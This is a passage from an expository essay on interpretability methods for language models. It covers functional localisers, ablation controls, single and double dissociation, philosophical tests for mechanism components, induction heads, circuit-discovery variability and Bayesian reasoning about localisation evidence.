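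*On Emergent Social World Models* used much larger sets. It based four theory-of-mind localisers on earlier brain studies, covering false beliefs, communication, economic games and moral intent, and used GPT-5 to write 100 new stimuli for each condition. The study tested whether models use the same mechanisms for theory of mind and for pragmatics, which is working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Across 48 models, accuracy on the two kinds of task correlated at 0.68. Theory-of-mind scores also predicted pragmatics scores better than general language scores did, after allowing for model size and type.

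That correlation can't show that the two abilities share units, since a well-trained model tends to do well at many things. The study relies on its localisers to test for shared units, and it calls its overall evidence for shared machinery "suggestive". It reports causal evidence for localised theory-of-mind units, whereas the smaller set of stories had provided little. This improvement fits the explanation that the earlier sample was too small. But the arithmetic localiser already had 100 problems per condition and still gave mixed results, so small samples can't be the whole problem.

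### Why random units are a weak control

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* argues that the damage to language may come from outlier units. In some models, certain units have values up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and even storing those values less precisely severely harms performance. Setting them to zero is a far bigger change. Zeroing one unit with a value of 20 changes a layer as much, in squared distance, as zeroing 400 units with a value of 1.

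It is less clear whether the localiser would select such units. The paper argues that methods based on differences in activity tend to find them because their values are large. This is true of the raw difference, but the t-statistic divides the difference by its standard error. Multiplying all of a unit's values by 20 would multiply both the difference and its standard error by 20, so t would stay the same. An outlier would therefore reach the top of the ranking only if it consistently distinguished sentences from non-words. That could well happen, and when a selected set has only 46 units, a few outliers might account for most of the damage.

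Ablating random units would rarely reveal this. Suppose a model has 10 outliers outside the selected set. A random draw of 0.125% of the units would include at least one of them only about 1% of the time, and a draw of 1% would do so about 10% of the time. Most random ablations would therefore look harmless, whatever the selected units do. In Gemma 2B, a random draw may have included important units. The model's SyntaxGym score hardly changed when AlKhamissi and colleagues removed a random 0.5% of its units, but fell from 80% to 66% on average when they removed a random 1%.

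A better control would match the selected units in everything except their preference for sentences. For each selected unit, a researcher could pick a replacement that

- comes from the same layer, since early damage affects everything after it;
- has a similar average size and a similar spread of values; and
- responds about equally to sentences and non-words.

The control set should also match how the selected units are distributed across layers and positions. Each layer adds to the list of numbers it receives, so a localiser may select the same position in that list in ten consecutive layers. Zeroing one position in all ten layers suppresses it far more thoroughly than zeroing ten scattered units suppresses any one of them. A suitable control would zero a different position in the same ten layers.

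The result also depends on how the units are switched off. A unit's value is seldom zero during normal use, so setting many units to zero can put the model in a state that never occurred in training. Replacing each value with the unit's average disrupts the model less. Copying in the unit's value from a different real input keeps it within its normal range, although an unusual combination of values could still disrupt the model. If ablating the language units under these conditions still did much more damage than ablating matched units, the size and position of the language units would not explain the difference.

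### Units for grammar

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, used a narrower contrast. They took 67 grammatical phenomena from BLiMP, each with 1,000 pairs of sentences, and searched seven models for units whose activity differed between the grammatical and ungrammatical versions. A pair might be "the keys are here" and "the keys is here". Because the two versions are almost the same, this contrast removes many of the differences between sentences and non-words, such as the number of familiar words.

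For each phenomenon, the researchers selected the top 1% of units twice, using a different half of the pairs each time. The two selections shared between 63% and 95% of their units, compared with the 1% expected by chance. The researchers then removed the units chosen with one half of the pairs by setting them to zero, and tested the model on the other half. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units. The average drop ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek to 20.9 in Gemma. Replacing the units' values with their averages also reduced accuracy more than doing the same to random units, so the use of zeros can't be the whole explanation.

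Phenomena with more consistent units did not show significantly larger drops in performance after ablation. So a unit's consistent response to a phenomenon is a poor guide to how much the model's performance depends on that unit.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues also tried to rule out outliers, meaning units with unusually large values. They took only grammatical sentences, labelled half of them "ungrammatical" at random, and repeated the selection on two halves of the data. They found an overlap of 1.03%, almost exactly chance, and argue that outliers would have produced a high one. But random labels give every unit a t-statistic that varies around zero, however large its values are, so the overlap would be near 1% even in a model full of outliers. The control confirms that size alone doesn't get a unit selected, but it can't show whether some of the units selected with the real labels are outliers,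 or whether ablating those outliers causes most of the damage.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared the units selected for three kinds of agreement, in which one word has to match another: verbs with subjects, determiners with nouns ("this key", "these keys"), and pronouns such as "herself" with the words they refer to. Their main finding was that units selected for one kind of agreement overlapped by 15% to 23% with those selected for another, but by only 6% to 8% with those selected for other kinds of grammar. They found a similar pattern in Russian and, less consistently, in Chinese. In one multilingual model tested on 57 languages, languages with more similar grammar shared more units for subject–verb agreement.

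One of their controls complicates this. They replaced a noun or verb in grammatical sentences with another of similar length and frequency, which left the grammar intact but changed the meaning. Of the units this contrast selected, 13% were also agreement units. They take this lower overlap as a sign that the agreement units mainly track grammar. Yet 13% is only just below the lowest overlap between categories of agreement, and well above the figures for other kinds of grammar. Some of these units may be responding to unexpected words, whether the grammar or the meaning makes them unexpected.

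Finding shared units also doesn't show that the model uses the same process for every kind of agreement. To test that, a researcher could remove the units for subject-verb agreement and see whether determiner-noun agreement suffers more than other grammar does. Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that the importance of the shared units still needs causal tests.

### An audit of 17 models

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) repeated four types of brain-inspired study on 17 models, from 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, and varied the methods to see how much findings like these depend on the researcher's choices.

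Wu and colleagues checked single units that seem to respond to a single concept, such as Paris. They measured selectivity by d′, the distance between a unit's average response to the concept and to other text, in standard deviations. In a representative model, d′ was about 6 on the data used to choose the units and about 2 on held-out data. For several concepts, the held-out figure was lower than for made-up concepts with no real content. Choosing and measuring the units on the same data had inflated their apparent selectivity. Even the best units gave little control over the model. Forcing one to a high value degraded the text instead of making the model write about the concept.

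In a second check, Wu and colleagues gave the models the numbers from 1 to 40 and ranked units by the linear correlation between the number and the unit's response. The responses of all the top units rose or fell steadily as the numbers increased. Some neurons in animal brains instead respond most to one number and less and less to numbers further from it, which gives a bell-shaped curve. A researcher might therefore have concluded that models represent numbers differently from brains.

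The ranking rule guaranteed this result, because a unit whose response rises to a peak halfway through the range and then falls evenly has zero linear correlation with the number, however precisely it is tuned. When Wu and colleagues instead ranked units by how well a quadratic curve fitted their responses, they found bell-shaped units in every model. These made up as much as 43% of the top 30 in one Llama model but were rare in the Qwen models. Testing on new data would not have exposed the mistake, because the responses of the units chosen by the linear rule would still have risen or fallen steadily with the number.

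Some of the bell-shaped units seem to respond to quantity and not just to particular digits. In the Llama, Phi and Mistral families, their responses to numerals such as "17" correlated with their responses to number words such as "seventeen" at about 0.6 to 0.7, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 for random units.

The audit also covered steering, in which a researcher adds a fixed list of numbers to a model's internal activity to push it towards a concept. With a common but uncalibrated method, steering seemed to work better in larger models. The trend was no longer statistically significant when Wu and colleagues scaled each push to the typical size of the model's activity and used separate concepts to choose the layer and strength. The estimated effect still rose with model size, so they can't rule out a moderate trend.

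The most consistent result was that a linear formula could predict the latitude and longitude of held-out cities from a model's activity when it read their names. This held in all 17 models, and the formula accounted for roughly half of the variation. Wu and colleagues think the result is stable because it requires no choice of units and no intervention. But it supports only the weak claim that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

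### Single and double dissociation

Their last check used ablation to look for separate English and Chinese units. It relies on an idea from the study of brain damage. In a *single dissociation*, damage to a component harms one ability more than another. This is weak evidence that the component serves the first ability in particular, because that ability may be more fragile. Cold, for example, usually impairs a person's ability to thread a needle more than their ability to open a door, but this doesn't show that the hand has a part for threading needles.

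A *double dissociation* adds the opposite case, in which damage elsewhere harms the second ability more than the first. The patient H.M. could repeat a short list of digits but could not form new memories of events. In 1970 the neuropsychologists Tim Shallice and Elizabeth Warrington described a patient, K.F., who could repeat only one or two digits but whose long-term learning was normal. If H.M. had lost the ability to form new memories only because it is more easily damaged, K.F. should have lost it too.

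This standard is difficult to apply to the language units, because removing them harms every task posed in words. For arithmetic and theory of mind, Jamaa and colleagues tested half of a double dissociation and found the opposite of what it requires. Removing the arithmetic units harmed theory-of-mind performance more than removing the theory-of-mind units did.

English and Chinese are easier to compare, since a model can process either without the other. Wu and colleagues selected units for each language, removed them, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting held-out sentences in both languages. Removing the Chinese units harmed Chinese prediction significantly more than English in all 17 models, but removing the English units harmed English prediction significantly more than Chinese in only five, so only those five showed a full double dissociation.

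But requiring both halves may be too strict if one language is more fragile. Suppose that any damage harms Chinese more than English by an amount g. Let c be the extra harm that the Chinese units do to Chinese when removed, and e the extra harm that the English units do to English. Then:

- removing the Chinese units harms Chinese more than English by c + g;
- removing the English units harms English more than Chinese by e − g.

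A large g can hide the second effect even if e is positive. Adding the two lines cancels g and leaves c + e. Wu and colleagues calculated this sum, the interaction, and found that it was significantly positive in all 17 models. In Llama 3.1 70B, for example, it was 8.8 − 4.2 = 4.6. So every model has some units that matter more for one language than for the other, at least if fragility adds to the harm in this simple way.

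The claim that only Chinese has reliably separate units also depended on how Wu and colleagues chose the units. In the main test, they chose units by their estimated contribution, calculated by multiplying a unit's activity by the rate at which the model's prediction error changes with that activity. In nine models they also chose units by how much more active the units were for one language, which is closer to what a functional localiser does. By that method, the Chinese units passed in seven of the nine models, and the English units also passed in seven. Wu and colleagues say the asymmetry flips, but by these counts it disappears. They had only 44 sentences per language, 12 of them for testing, so a larger sample might change some of the counts.

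Even a clear double dissociation would not prove that a model has separate modules for Chinese and English. Suppose both languages use the same two sets of units, X and Y, but Chinese relies on X for 60% of its performance and on Y for 40%, while English does the reverse. Removing X would harm Chinese more and removing Y would harm English more, even though both languages use both sets.

The psychologist David Plaut demonstrated this in 1995 with a small neural network that turned written words into meanings and then into speech. No part of the network was reserved for concrete words such as "chair" or abstract ones such as "truth". Damage to the connections from spelling to meaning impaired its reading of abstract words more, while severe damage to the connections that corrected errors in meaning impaired its reading of concrete words more. Concrete words relied more on the correcting connections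 because their meanings had more features, which helped those connections repair a partly wrong meaning.

Plaut also repeated each kind of damage many times, removing the same proportion of connections from the same place but choosing them at random. Some cases showed a pattern opposite to the average. A neuropsychologist who saw two cases with opposite patterns could have reported a double dissociation, even though both had the same kind of damage. With a language model, researchers can avoid this by selecting units several times with different stimuli and checking that each ablation gives the same pattern.

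## From a located function to a specific mechanism

Ablation can show that a behaviour depends on a set of units, and a localiser can show that those units respond when the behaviour occurs. A mechanism also includes the operations and organisation of its parts, which a list of units leaves out. To get from the list to the mechanism, a researcher has to show that the parts belong to it and then work out how they produce the behaviour. Some researchers would already call the set of units a mechanism. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) counts a set of components that activate for specific inputs and trigger a behaviour as an "internal mechanism", and the language units meet that standard.

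### What makes a part a component

In 2007 the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test for whether a part belongs, which he called mutual manipulability. Suppose a system S does something, ψ, and an entity X does something, φ. To establish that X's φ-ing is a component of the mechanism for S's ψ-ing, it is enough to show three things:

1. X is part of S.
2. Under the conditions at issue, some change to X's φ-ing changes S's ψ-ing.
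3. Under the same conditions, some change to S's ψ-ing changes X's φ-ing.

*Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) gives the example of a roundworm that backs away when something touches its head. If a researcher disables a certain touch neuron and the worm no longer backs away, the neuron meets the second condition. This experiment is bottom-up because the researcher alters the part and observes the whole. If the researcher taps the worm's head and the neuron fires as the worm backs away, the neuron meets the third condition, and the experiment is top-down.

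A functional localiser is a top-down experiment, because the researcher has the model process sentences and records which units respond. Ablation is a bottom-up experiment. The language units that AlKhamissi and colleagues selected meet both conditions of Craver's test, so by that test they are components of the mechanism for processing language.

Almost every unit in a language model would pass this test, though, if it were taken literally. Nearly all of them take different values when the text changes, and setting nearly any of them to zero shifts the model's output at least slightly. Because the test requires only "some change", it can't distinguish a unit that matters a great deal from one that hardly matters. The comparison with random units is therefore necessary.

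Philosophers also disagree about what a failed test means. In *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, Baumgartner and Gebharter read Craver's conditions as both necessary and sufficient, so anything that fails one is not a component. Craver and colleagues reply that Craver offered them only as sufficient. On their reading, a part is irrelevant if neither experiment has any effect, and the matter is undecided if only one does. This second reading is safer for localisation, because a unit that responds to sentences but whose removal does no harm might have a backup.

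### Changing the whole without changing the parts

Baumgartner and Gebharter's main objection is to the third condition. Craver took his idea of an intervention from the philosopher James Woodward, who requires that an intervention on one thing affect a second thing only by way of the first. For example, a doctor who wants to know whether lowering a fever speeds recovery shouldn't use a drug that also kills the bacteria. With that requirement, the argument is:

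1. A top-down intervention has to change the behaviour, and change the part only through the behaviour.
2. A behaviour cannot change unless at least one of the parts that make it up changes too.
3. A whole and its parts do not cause changes in one another, because they are not separate things.
4. So whatever changes the behaviour must reach some part by a route that does not go through the behaviour.
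5. So there are no top-down interventions of the kind Craver needs, and nothing could pass his test.

Their example is the *Mimosa*, a plant that folds its leaves when someone touches it. The folding consists of cells releasing potassium ions, losing pressure and collapsing, so the touch does not first fold the leaf and thereby release the ions. Localisers work in the same way. A sentence changes the values of units in the early layers, which change the values of units in later layers, and the model's processing of the sentence consists of those changes.

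Baumgartner and Gebharter want to keep the test, so they relax the definition of an intervention and add a further requirement. They call an intervention "fat-handed" if it directly changes both the whole and a part. If the folding and the release of ions were separate effects of touch, researchers should eventually find something that folds the leaf without affecting the cells. If everything that folds the leaf also affects the cells, the best explanation is that the cells' activity is part of the folding. This evidence is inductive, so a later experiment could overturn the conclusion.

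Craver and colleagues instead give up the idea of intervening on the whole. They describe the behaviour by its input and output, such as the tap on the worm's head and its movement backwards, and ask whether the part lies on a causal path between them. Four results are jointly sufficient:

- **Inhibition:** when the input occurs but the researcher suppresses the part's activity, the output changes or does not occur.
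- **Stimulation:** when the researcher stimulates the part directly, the output occurs.
- **Activation:** when the input occurs and the output follows, the part is active.
- **Matching:** the activity in the first two experiments is of the same kind as in the third, and the ranges of its values overlap.

The matching condition excludes effects that could not occur in normal operation. A researcher can kill the worm's touch neuron by overstimulating it, but brushing the worm's head with a hair never kills it, so the neuron's death is not part of the response to touch.

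This account resolves the objection because each experiment now tests an ordinary causal claim, that an earlier event causes a later one. It also shows that the evidence about language units lacks a successful stimulation result. The localiser provides the activation result and ablation provides the inhibition result, but when Wu and colleagues stimulated single units in their audit, this did not produce the expected output. Matching is also doubtful, since ablation sets a unit to zero, which may be well outside its normal range.

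The units may still be components despite this. Craver and colleagues point out that their test misses some parts. If a surgeon removes one kidney, the other takes over, so the inhibition experiment may show no effect. A bicycle's bottom bracket, which holds the spindle between the pedals, is needed for pedalling, but it doesn't change when someone pedals, and nobody can make the bicycle move by acting on it. A unit with a large, nearly constant value could play a similar role in a language model.

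Baumgartner and Casini, in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, deny that the revised account preserves the spirit of the original. *Rethinking interlevel experiments* accepts that the revision removes the incoherence, but argues that it does so by reducing being a part of a mechanism to being a step in a causal chain. This objection is serious for anyone who thinks parthood and causation are different relations, but it matters less to someone studying a language model, who would run the same experiments either way.

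### Choosing parts relative to a behaviour

In every version of the test, a researcher first picks a behaviour and then counts only the parts that matter to it as components. Explaining the behaviour by citing those components may therefore look circular.

Craver and colleagues accept that mechanisms are relative to behaviours. They say that a worm has no mechanism as such, only mechanisms for particular activities, such as turning. A stopped clock has working parts only in the sense that we can imagine it running and ask which parts would contribute.

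In the earlier example of a radio, whether the power cable passes Craver's original test depends on the behaviour chosen. If the behaviour is playing music, the cable passes, because unplugging it silences the radio and switching the radio on makes current flow through it. If the behaviour is selecting one station and not another, the cable meets only one of the two conditions. Unplugging it still prevents the radio from selecting a station, but turning the dial makes almost no difference to the current.

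A researcher can describe the behaviour without mentioning the parts, so this is not a vicious circle. For example, "gives the grammatical sentence of each pair a higher probability" specifies an input and an output, but not which units contribute, how many there are or what they do. The reasoning would become circular if "language processing" meant whatever the language units do. It could also become circular if the researcher changed which behaviour is being explained after seeing the results. Suppose removing some units has no effect on grammar but happens to harm spelling, and the researcher then uses the same test to claim a mechanism for spelling. This repeats the fault of choosing and measuring on the same data.

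So the relativity is harmless, but it limits what a localiser can establish. Even if a part passes every test for belonging to a mechanism, the mechanism might work in more than one way. Philosophers who discuss this possibility for minds in general call it multiple realisation, and one example in language models is simple enough to follow step by step.

### Induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that helps a model continue a sequence it has already seen. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic found that these heads form abruptly early in training, around when models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. They suggested that induction heads might account for most of that ability, although for large models their evidence was mainly correlational.

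Researchers find the heads with a kind of localiser. They give the model a sequence of random tokens and then repeat it. Knowledge of English is no help with random tokens, so the model can predict the second copy only by using the first. Suppose the sequence is "fig lamp sock moss" followed by "fig lamp sock":

| Position | Current token | Correct next token | Position an induction head attends to |
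|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | fig | lamp | 2 (lamp) |
| 6 | lamp | sock | 3 (sock) |
| 7 | sock | moss | 4 (moss) |

At position 5 the current token is "fig". "Fig" also appeared at position 1, followed by "lamp", so the head puts most of its attention on "lamp" and raises the probability that "lamp" comes next. The head's score is the average share of its attention that falls on the positions in the last column. Shares of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would give a score of 0.8. A head that spread its attention evenly over all the tokens so far would have shares of 1/5, 1/6 and 1/7, for a score of about 0.17.

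The attention score alone doesn't show what the head passes on. A head could attend to "lamp" and make it *less* likely as the next token, so Olsson and colleagues also required that an induction head raise the probability of the token it attends to.

### Different ways to get the same score

For each token, an attention head computes a list of numbers called a query from the current position, and another list called a key from every position it can draw on. The better a key matches the query, the more attention that position receives. At position 5 the query comes from "fig", but the head has to attend to "lamp". Something therefore has to connect the two, and several arrangements would do it:

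1. **Matching the previous token.** An earlier head adds to each position a record of the token before it, so position 2 now carries "lamp" and "comes after fig". In the later head, the query from "fig" matches keys that carry "comes after fig".
2. **Position arithmetic.** At position 5, an earlier head attends to the first "fig" and copies its position, which is 1. The later head turns this into a query for the position one further on, which is 2.
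3. **Matching a longer stretch.** This is like the first arrangement, except that the record covers two or more preceding tokens.
4. **Keeping a fixed distance.** The head always attends three positions back. In the table above, every correct position happens to be three back, so this head gets a high score without comparing any tokens.

Nelson Elhage and colleagues worked out the first arrangement in 2021 by studying two-layer models. The second is possible only in models where each token's list of numbers includes its position. The fourth would not be induction, but a score on sequences of a single length can't rule it out.

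Some simple tests distinguish these arrangements:

| Change | Previous token | Position arithmetic | Longer stretch | Fixed distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert two other tokens between the two copies | Still attends to "lamp" | Still attends to "lamp" | Still attends to "lamp" | Attends to "moss" |
| Erase the record at position 2 of what came before it | Loses "lamp" | No effect | Loses "lamp" | No effect |
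| At position 5, replace the copied position 1 with 2 | No effect | Attends to "sock" | No effect | No effect |

To tell the first arrangement from the third, a researcher needs a token that has appeared twice with different neighbours. Suppose the text contains "moss fig lamp", later "sock fig pen", and ends with "moss fig". A head that matches one token should divide its attention between "lamp" and "pen", whereas a head that matches two should favour "lamp". Short random sequences rarely contain such a token, because a model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens.

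The first test in the table and the one with two neighbours require only new inputs. The other two require the researcher to change values inside the model and to know where the relevant information is stored. The arrangements can coexist, so evidence for one doesn't rule out the others.

In the original experiment, all four heads could pass Craver's test. Each attends to the right token when the sequence repeats, and removing any of them could make the model worse at continuing the sequence. The score and the ablation would therefore justify calling each head part of the copying mechanism, but they would not show which arrangement the model uses.

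### Heads chosen by other scores

Olsson and colleagues measured a model's use of context by how much better it predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Another measure is few-shot accuracy, which is how well a model does a task after seeing a few examples in the prompt. In 2025 Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared induction heads with "function vector" heads in 12 language models. Researchers choose function vector heads by a causal score. They take a prompt with scrambled examples, copy in the head's output from prompts with proper examples, and measure how much more likely the right answer becomes.

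Yin and Steinhardt found that few-shot accuracy depended mainly on the function vector heads, especially in larger models. This weakens the suggestion that induction heads account for most in-context learning, at least when researchers measure that learning by few-shot accuracy. Many of the function vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, so a head's label can become inaccurate as training continues.

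Sheridan Feucht and colleagues, also in 2025, distinguished heads that copy individual tokens from heads that copy whole words or their meanings. When they removed the token-copying heads, models paraphrased passages they would otherwise have copied word for word. A general loss of performance would not produce such a specific change, and the result suggests that models have two routes for repeating earlier text. Scoring heads on random tokens will mostly identify those on the token-copying route, because random tokens rarely form words.

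### Searching for whole circuits

A head like this works only with other parts, so researchers also look for the whole group. They treat a model as a network whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks (the parts of each layer that process each token separately). An edge connects two nodes when the output of the earlier one feeds into the later one. A circuit is a small set of nodes and edges that can recover much of the model's performance on a task.

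Automated methods find circuits by testing or estimating the importance of each edge. ACDC, a method from 2023, takes each edge in turn, replaces the information that passes along it with information from an altered prompt, and removes the edge if the output barely changes. This is functional localisation applied to connections. Because ACDC keeps the edges that preserve the behaviour, the resulting circuit is expected to reproduce that behaviour on the same prompts.

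Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two standards for an explanation of a model. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's. For example, two people can both work out that 17 × 6 is 102, one by adding 17 six times and the other by adding 60 and 42. Each person's working is behaviourally faithful to the other's, but not explanatorily faithful.

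Another way to check the proposed steps is to rebuild the mechanism. Rabiza describes a 2021 case in which OpenAI researchers worked out how a group of neurons in an image model detects curves, then built the same algorithm into a new network from scratch. If the rebuilt mechanism works, the steps are enough to do the job, although the original network could still do it differently.

### Several circuits in a very small network

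A made-up network shows why one behaviour can have several circuits. It has to output "yes" when exactly one of two inputs, x and y, is 1. Its three internal units are p, which equals x + y, and q and r, which each equal 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. The network outputs "yes" if p − 2q − 2r is above 0.5.

| Inputs | p | q | r | p − 2q − 2r | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
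| One is 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 | No |

If a researcher removes r, the result for two 1s becomes 2 − 2 = 0, and the answer is still "no". Removing q instead has the same effect. So p and q form a circuit that gets every answer right, and so do p and r. Removing both q and r makes the network answer "yes" to two 1s, so a correct circuit needs at least one of them. A search that removes units one at a time will keep whichever of the two it tests last.

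Even a single circuit can be described in more than one way. One could say that p and q compute "at least one, but not both", or that they count the 1s and cancel a count of two. If a researcher sets p to 2 while q and r stay at 0, the final value rises from 1 to 2. Only the counting description predicts this, but the answer remains "yes", so someone who looked only at the answers couldn't tell which description was better.

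Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that this problem arises systematically in toy networks that compute logical functions. They listed every candidate explanation and found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, that one circuit could have several interpretations, and that several algorithms could pass the usual causal tests on the same network. Such a complete listing is possible only in very small networks, so the work shows that the usual criteria can fail to pick out one explanation, but it doesn't show how often this happens in a language model.

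### Different circuits, same computation

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in language models. Their copying task, much like the test for induction heads, requires the model to predict D after A B C D … A B C. They sorted tokens into four bands by frequency in the training data, and added a control condition that sampled tokens according to that frequency. They ran ACDC three times for each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), which gave 75 circuits.

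The circuits for different bands contained different edges, and those for rare tokens were larger. These differences do not show that the models copy rare and common tokens by different mechanisms, because edges that ACDC had found for only one band also helped with the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core of edges shared by most of the bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that internal values could be swapped interchangeably between runs with tokens from different bands. Repeated searches within a single band produced different circuits too, so much of the variation seems to come from the search.

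A failure to find different mechanisms is informative only if the tests could have found them. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy from the prompt, and after another, it had to ignore the prompt and recall a memorised pair of tokens. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that the model used different groups of components for the two rules, and the procedure for comparing circuits then detected the difference. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave results similar to those for copying.

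This is good evidence against large differences in how these models copy rare and common tokens. It doesn't rule out small differences, since the tests could reliably detect an accuracy advantage only if it was at least about 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model. Nor does it rule out differences inside a component, such as a head that uses separate features for rare and common tokens. Finding that the circuits share a computation also doesn't show which computation it is, and the models could be matching previous tokens or longer stretches.

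The result also depended on how strictly Bayat Makou and colleagues tested a circuit. Suppose a circuit contains one edge from head 3 to head 9, but head 3 also feeds 50 other components. An edge-level test keeps only that edge, whereas a source-level test keeps all 51. The source-level test raised the apparent accuracy of circuits by up to 85 percentage points, which hid most of the differences between them. Researchers who claim that a circuit "reproduces the behaviour" therefore need to specify which connections they left in place.

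### Different settings, different circuits

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the settings of the search instead of the inputs. The search was run on GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges when each head's three kinds of input are counted separately. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Mahale combined options already available in published implementations, including different search objectives, ways to switch edges off and measures of success. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that passed the threshold.

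The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of the edges that appeared in either one, though this was well above the 0.3% or so expected for two random circuits of 200 edges. Mahale then used fixed rules to turn each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the European Union's AI Act, describing where the behaviour occurs and how widely it is spread. The statements differed for 73% of pairs. The most common statement (41%) described a widely distributed circuit in the early layers, and the next most common (28%) a sparse circuit in the late layers.

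Part of this disagreement arises because the circuits differ in size. But when Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and only asked whether they lay mainly in early, middle or late layers, 27% of pairs still disagreed, compared with 38% of pairs of random circuits. The searches had therefore found something about the model, but two analysts using them still couldn't be confident of reaching the same conclusion.

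Mahale argues that these circuits also behave differently, so they are not just versions of one mechanism like those Bayat Makou and colleagues found for copying. Pairs of circuits agreed about 60% of the time, barely more than expected by chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

This low agreement suggests that many of the circuits didn't reproduce the model's answers well. Two circuits that each gave the model's answer on 95% of prompts would have to agree with each other on at least 90%, but the average was 60%. About a third of the circuits had only 10 edges. More than half had passed on comprehensiveness, which reflects how much removing the circuit harms the model's performance and doesn't require the circuit to work alone. The study is strong evidence that reasonable settings can lead to conflicting claims, but weaker evidence that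 GPT-2 small has many different mechanisms for this task. It covers only one model and one task.

### Comparing heads or comparing connections

*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) shows that whether two circuits look alike can depend on the unit of comparison. Sheng and Fu trained transformers of about 416 million parameters to predict the next step of short logical proofs, in versions ranging from an ordinary dense model to one with 90% of its weights held at zero. Four of the nine tasks needed a single proof rule, and the other five combined several. Sheng and Fu wrote the rules and varied only the names and irrelevant details, so they knew the task stayed the same.

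When Sheng and Fu compared the dense model with one that had 75% of its weights set to zero, groups of connections overlapped little, in some cases hardly more than by chance. The ten top-scoring attention heads overlapped much more, but most of that agreement depended on how the program handled ties. Suppose the same 40 heads are tied in both models and the program must select ten. If it always takes the lowest-numbered heads, it will select the same ten in both models. If it selects at random, the two sets will share only 10 × 10 / 40 = 2.5 heads on average. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap between heads fell sharply.

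Low overlap is also hard to interpret here because, as with units, heads with the same number in separately trained models need not correspond. Comparing what the heads do would avoid this problem.

Sheng and Fu also tested function more directly. In models they had trained further with reinforcement learning, they looked for components that belonged to the circuit for a combined proof but not to the circuits for the single rules it used. Removing these components from a sparse model lowered its accuracy on combined proofs but left its accuracy on single rules largely intact. This suggests that the components help to combine the rules, though it doesn't show how.

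These studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they changed different things and compared the results at different levels:

| Study | What changed | Components | Edges | What the circuits do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | How common the tokens were | Not the main comparison | Clearly different | No reliable difference, in outputs or internal values |
| Mahale | Settings of the search | Main layers differ in 27% of pairs of equal size | Median overlap of 4% | Outputs agree barely more than chance |
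| Sheng and Fu | How many weights were zero | High overlap, but much lower with random tie-breaking | Low overlap | Extra components matter for combined proofs |

All three found that lists of edges vary a great deal, but Bayat Makou and colleagues disagree with Mahale about whether circuits with different edges do the same thing. Both may be right about their own circuits, since one study kept the search method fixed and the other deliberately varied it. To settle this, someone would have to take circuits from many settings, keep only those that reproduce the model's answers in a strict edge-level test, and swap internal values between them, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did across frequency bands.

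## When localisation gives independent evidence for a mechanism

A finding about a located component supports a claim about its function only if the finding was more probable under that claim than under its rivals. Bayes' rule in odds form, which Poldrack applied to activity in Broca's area, shows exactly why a circular argument provides no support.

### What a guaranteed result is worth

Let H be the hypothesis that a component performs a certain function, R a rival hypothesis and E a result. Seeing E multiplies the odds of H against R by the likelihood ratio, P(E | H) / P(E | R).

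Suppose the researcher's rule for choosing the component guarantees E. Then E has probability 1 whether H or R is true. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and observing E doesn't change the odds of H against R.

Suppose a researcher has 100 sets of units, all chosen because they respond more to sentences than to non-words. In 20 of the sets the units track the meaning of the sentence, and in the other 80 they track only common words. The researcher can't tell which are which, so the probability that a given set tracks meaning is 0.2. Showing again that the set responds more to sentences than to non-words leaves the probability at 0.2, because this is true of all 100 sets.

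The researcher then runs a new test, which 80% of the meaning sets and 20% of the word sets pass. The ratio of these pass rates is 4. Sixteen sets of each kind pass, so a set that passes has a 0.5 probability of being a meaning set. If a second test has the same pass rates and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, passing both tests raises the probability to 0.8.

But the 16 word sets may have passed the first test because of an artefact. For example, the test might have compared normal sentences with scrambled ones that happened to contain rarer words. If the second test has the same flaw, the 16 word sets will pass again, along with the 16 meaning sets, and the probability will stay at 0.5.

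| Evidence | Meaning sets remaining | Word sets remaining | Probability that a remaining set tracks meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 80 | 0.2 |
| A guaranteed result | 20 | 80 | 0.2 |
| One test with a ratio of 4 | 16 | 16 | 0.5 |
| A second, independent test with a ratio of 4 | 12.8 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| A second test with the first one's artefact | 16 | 16 | 0.5 |

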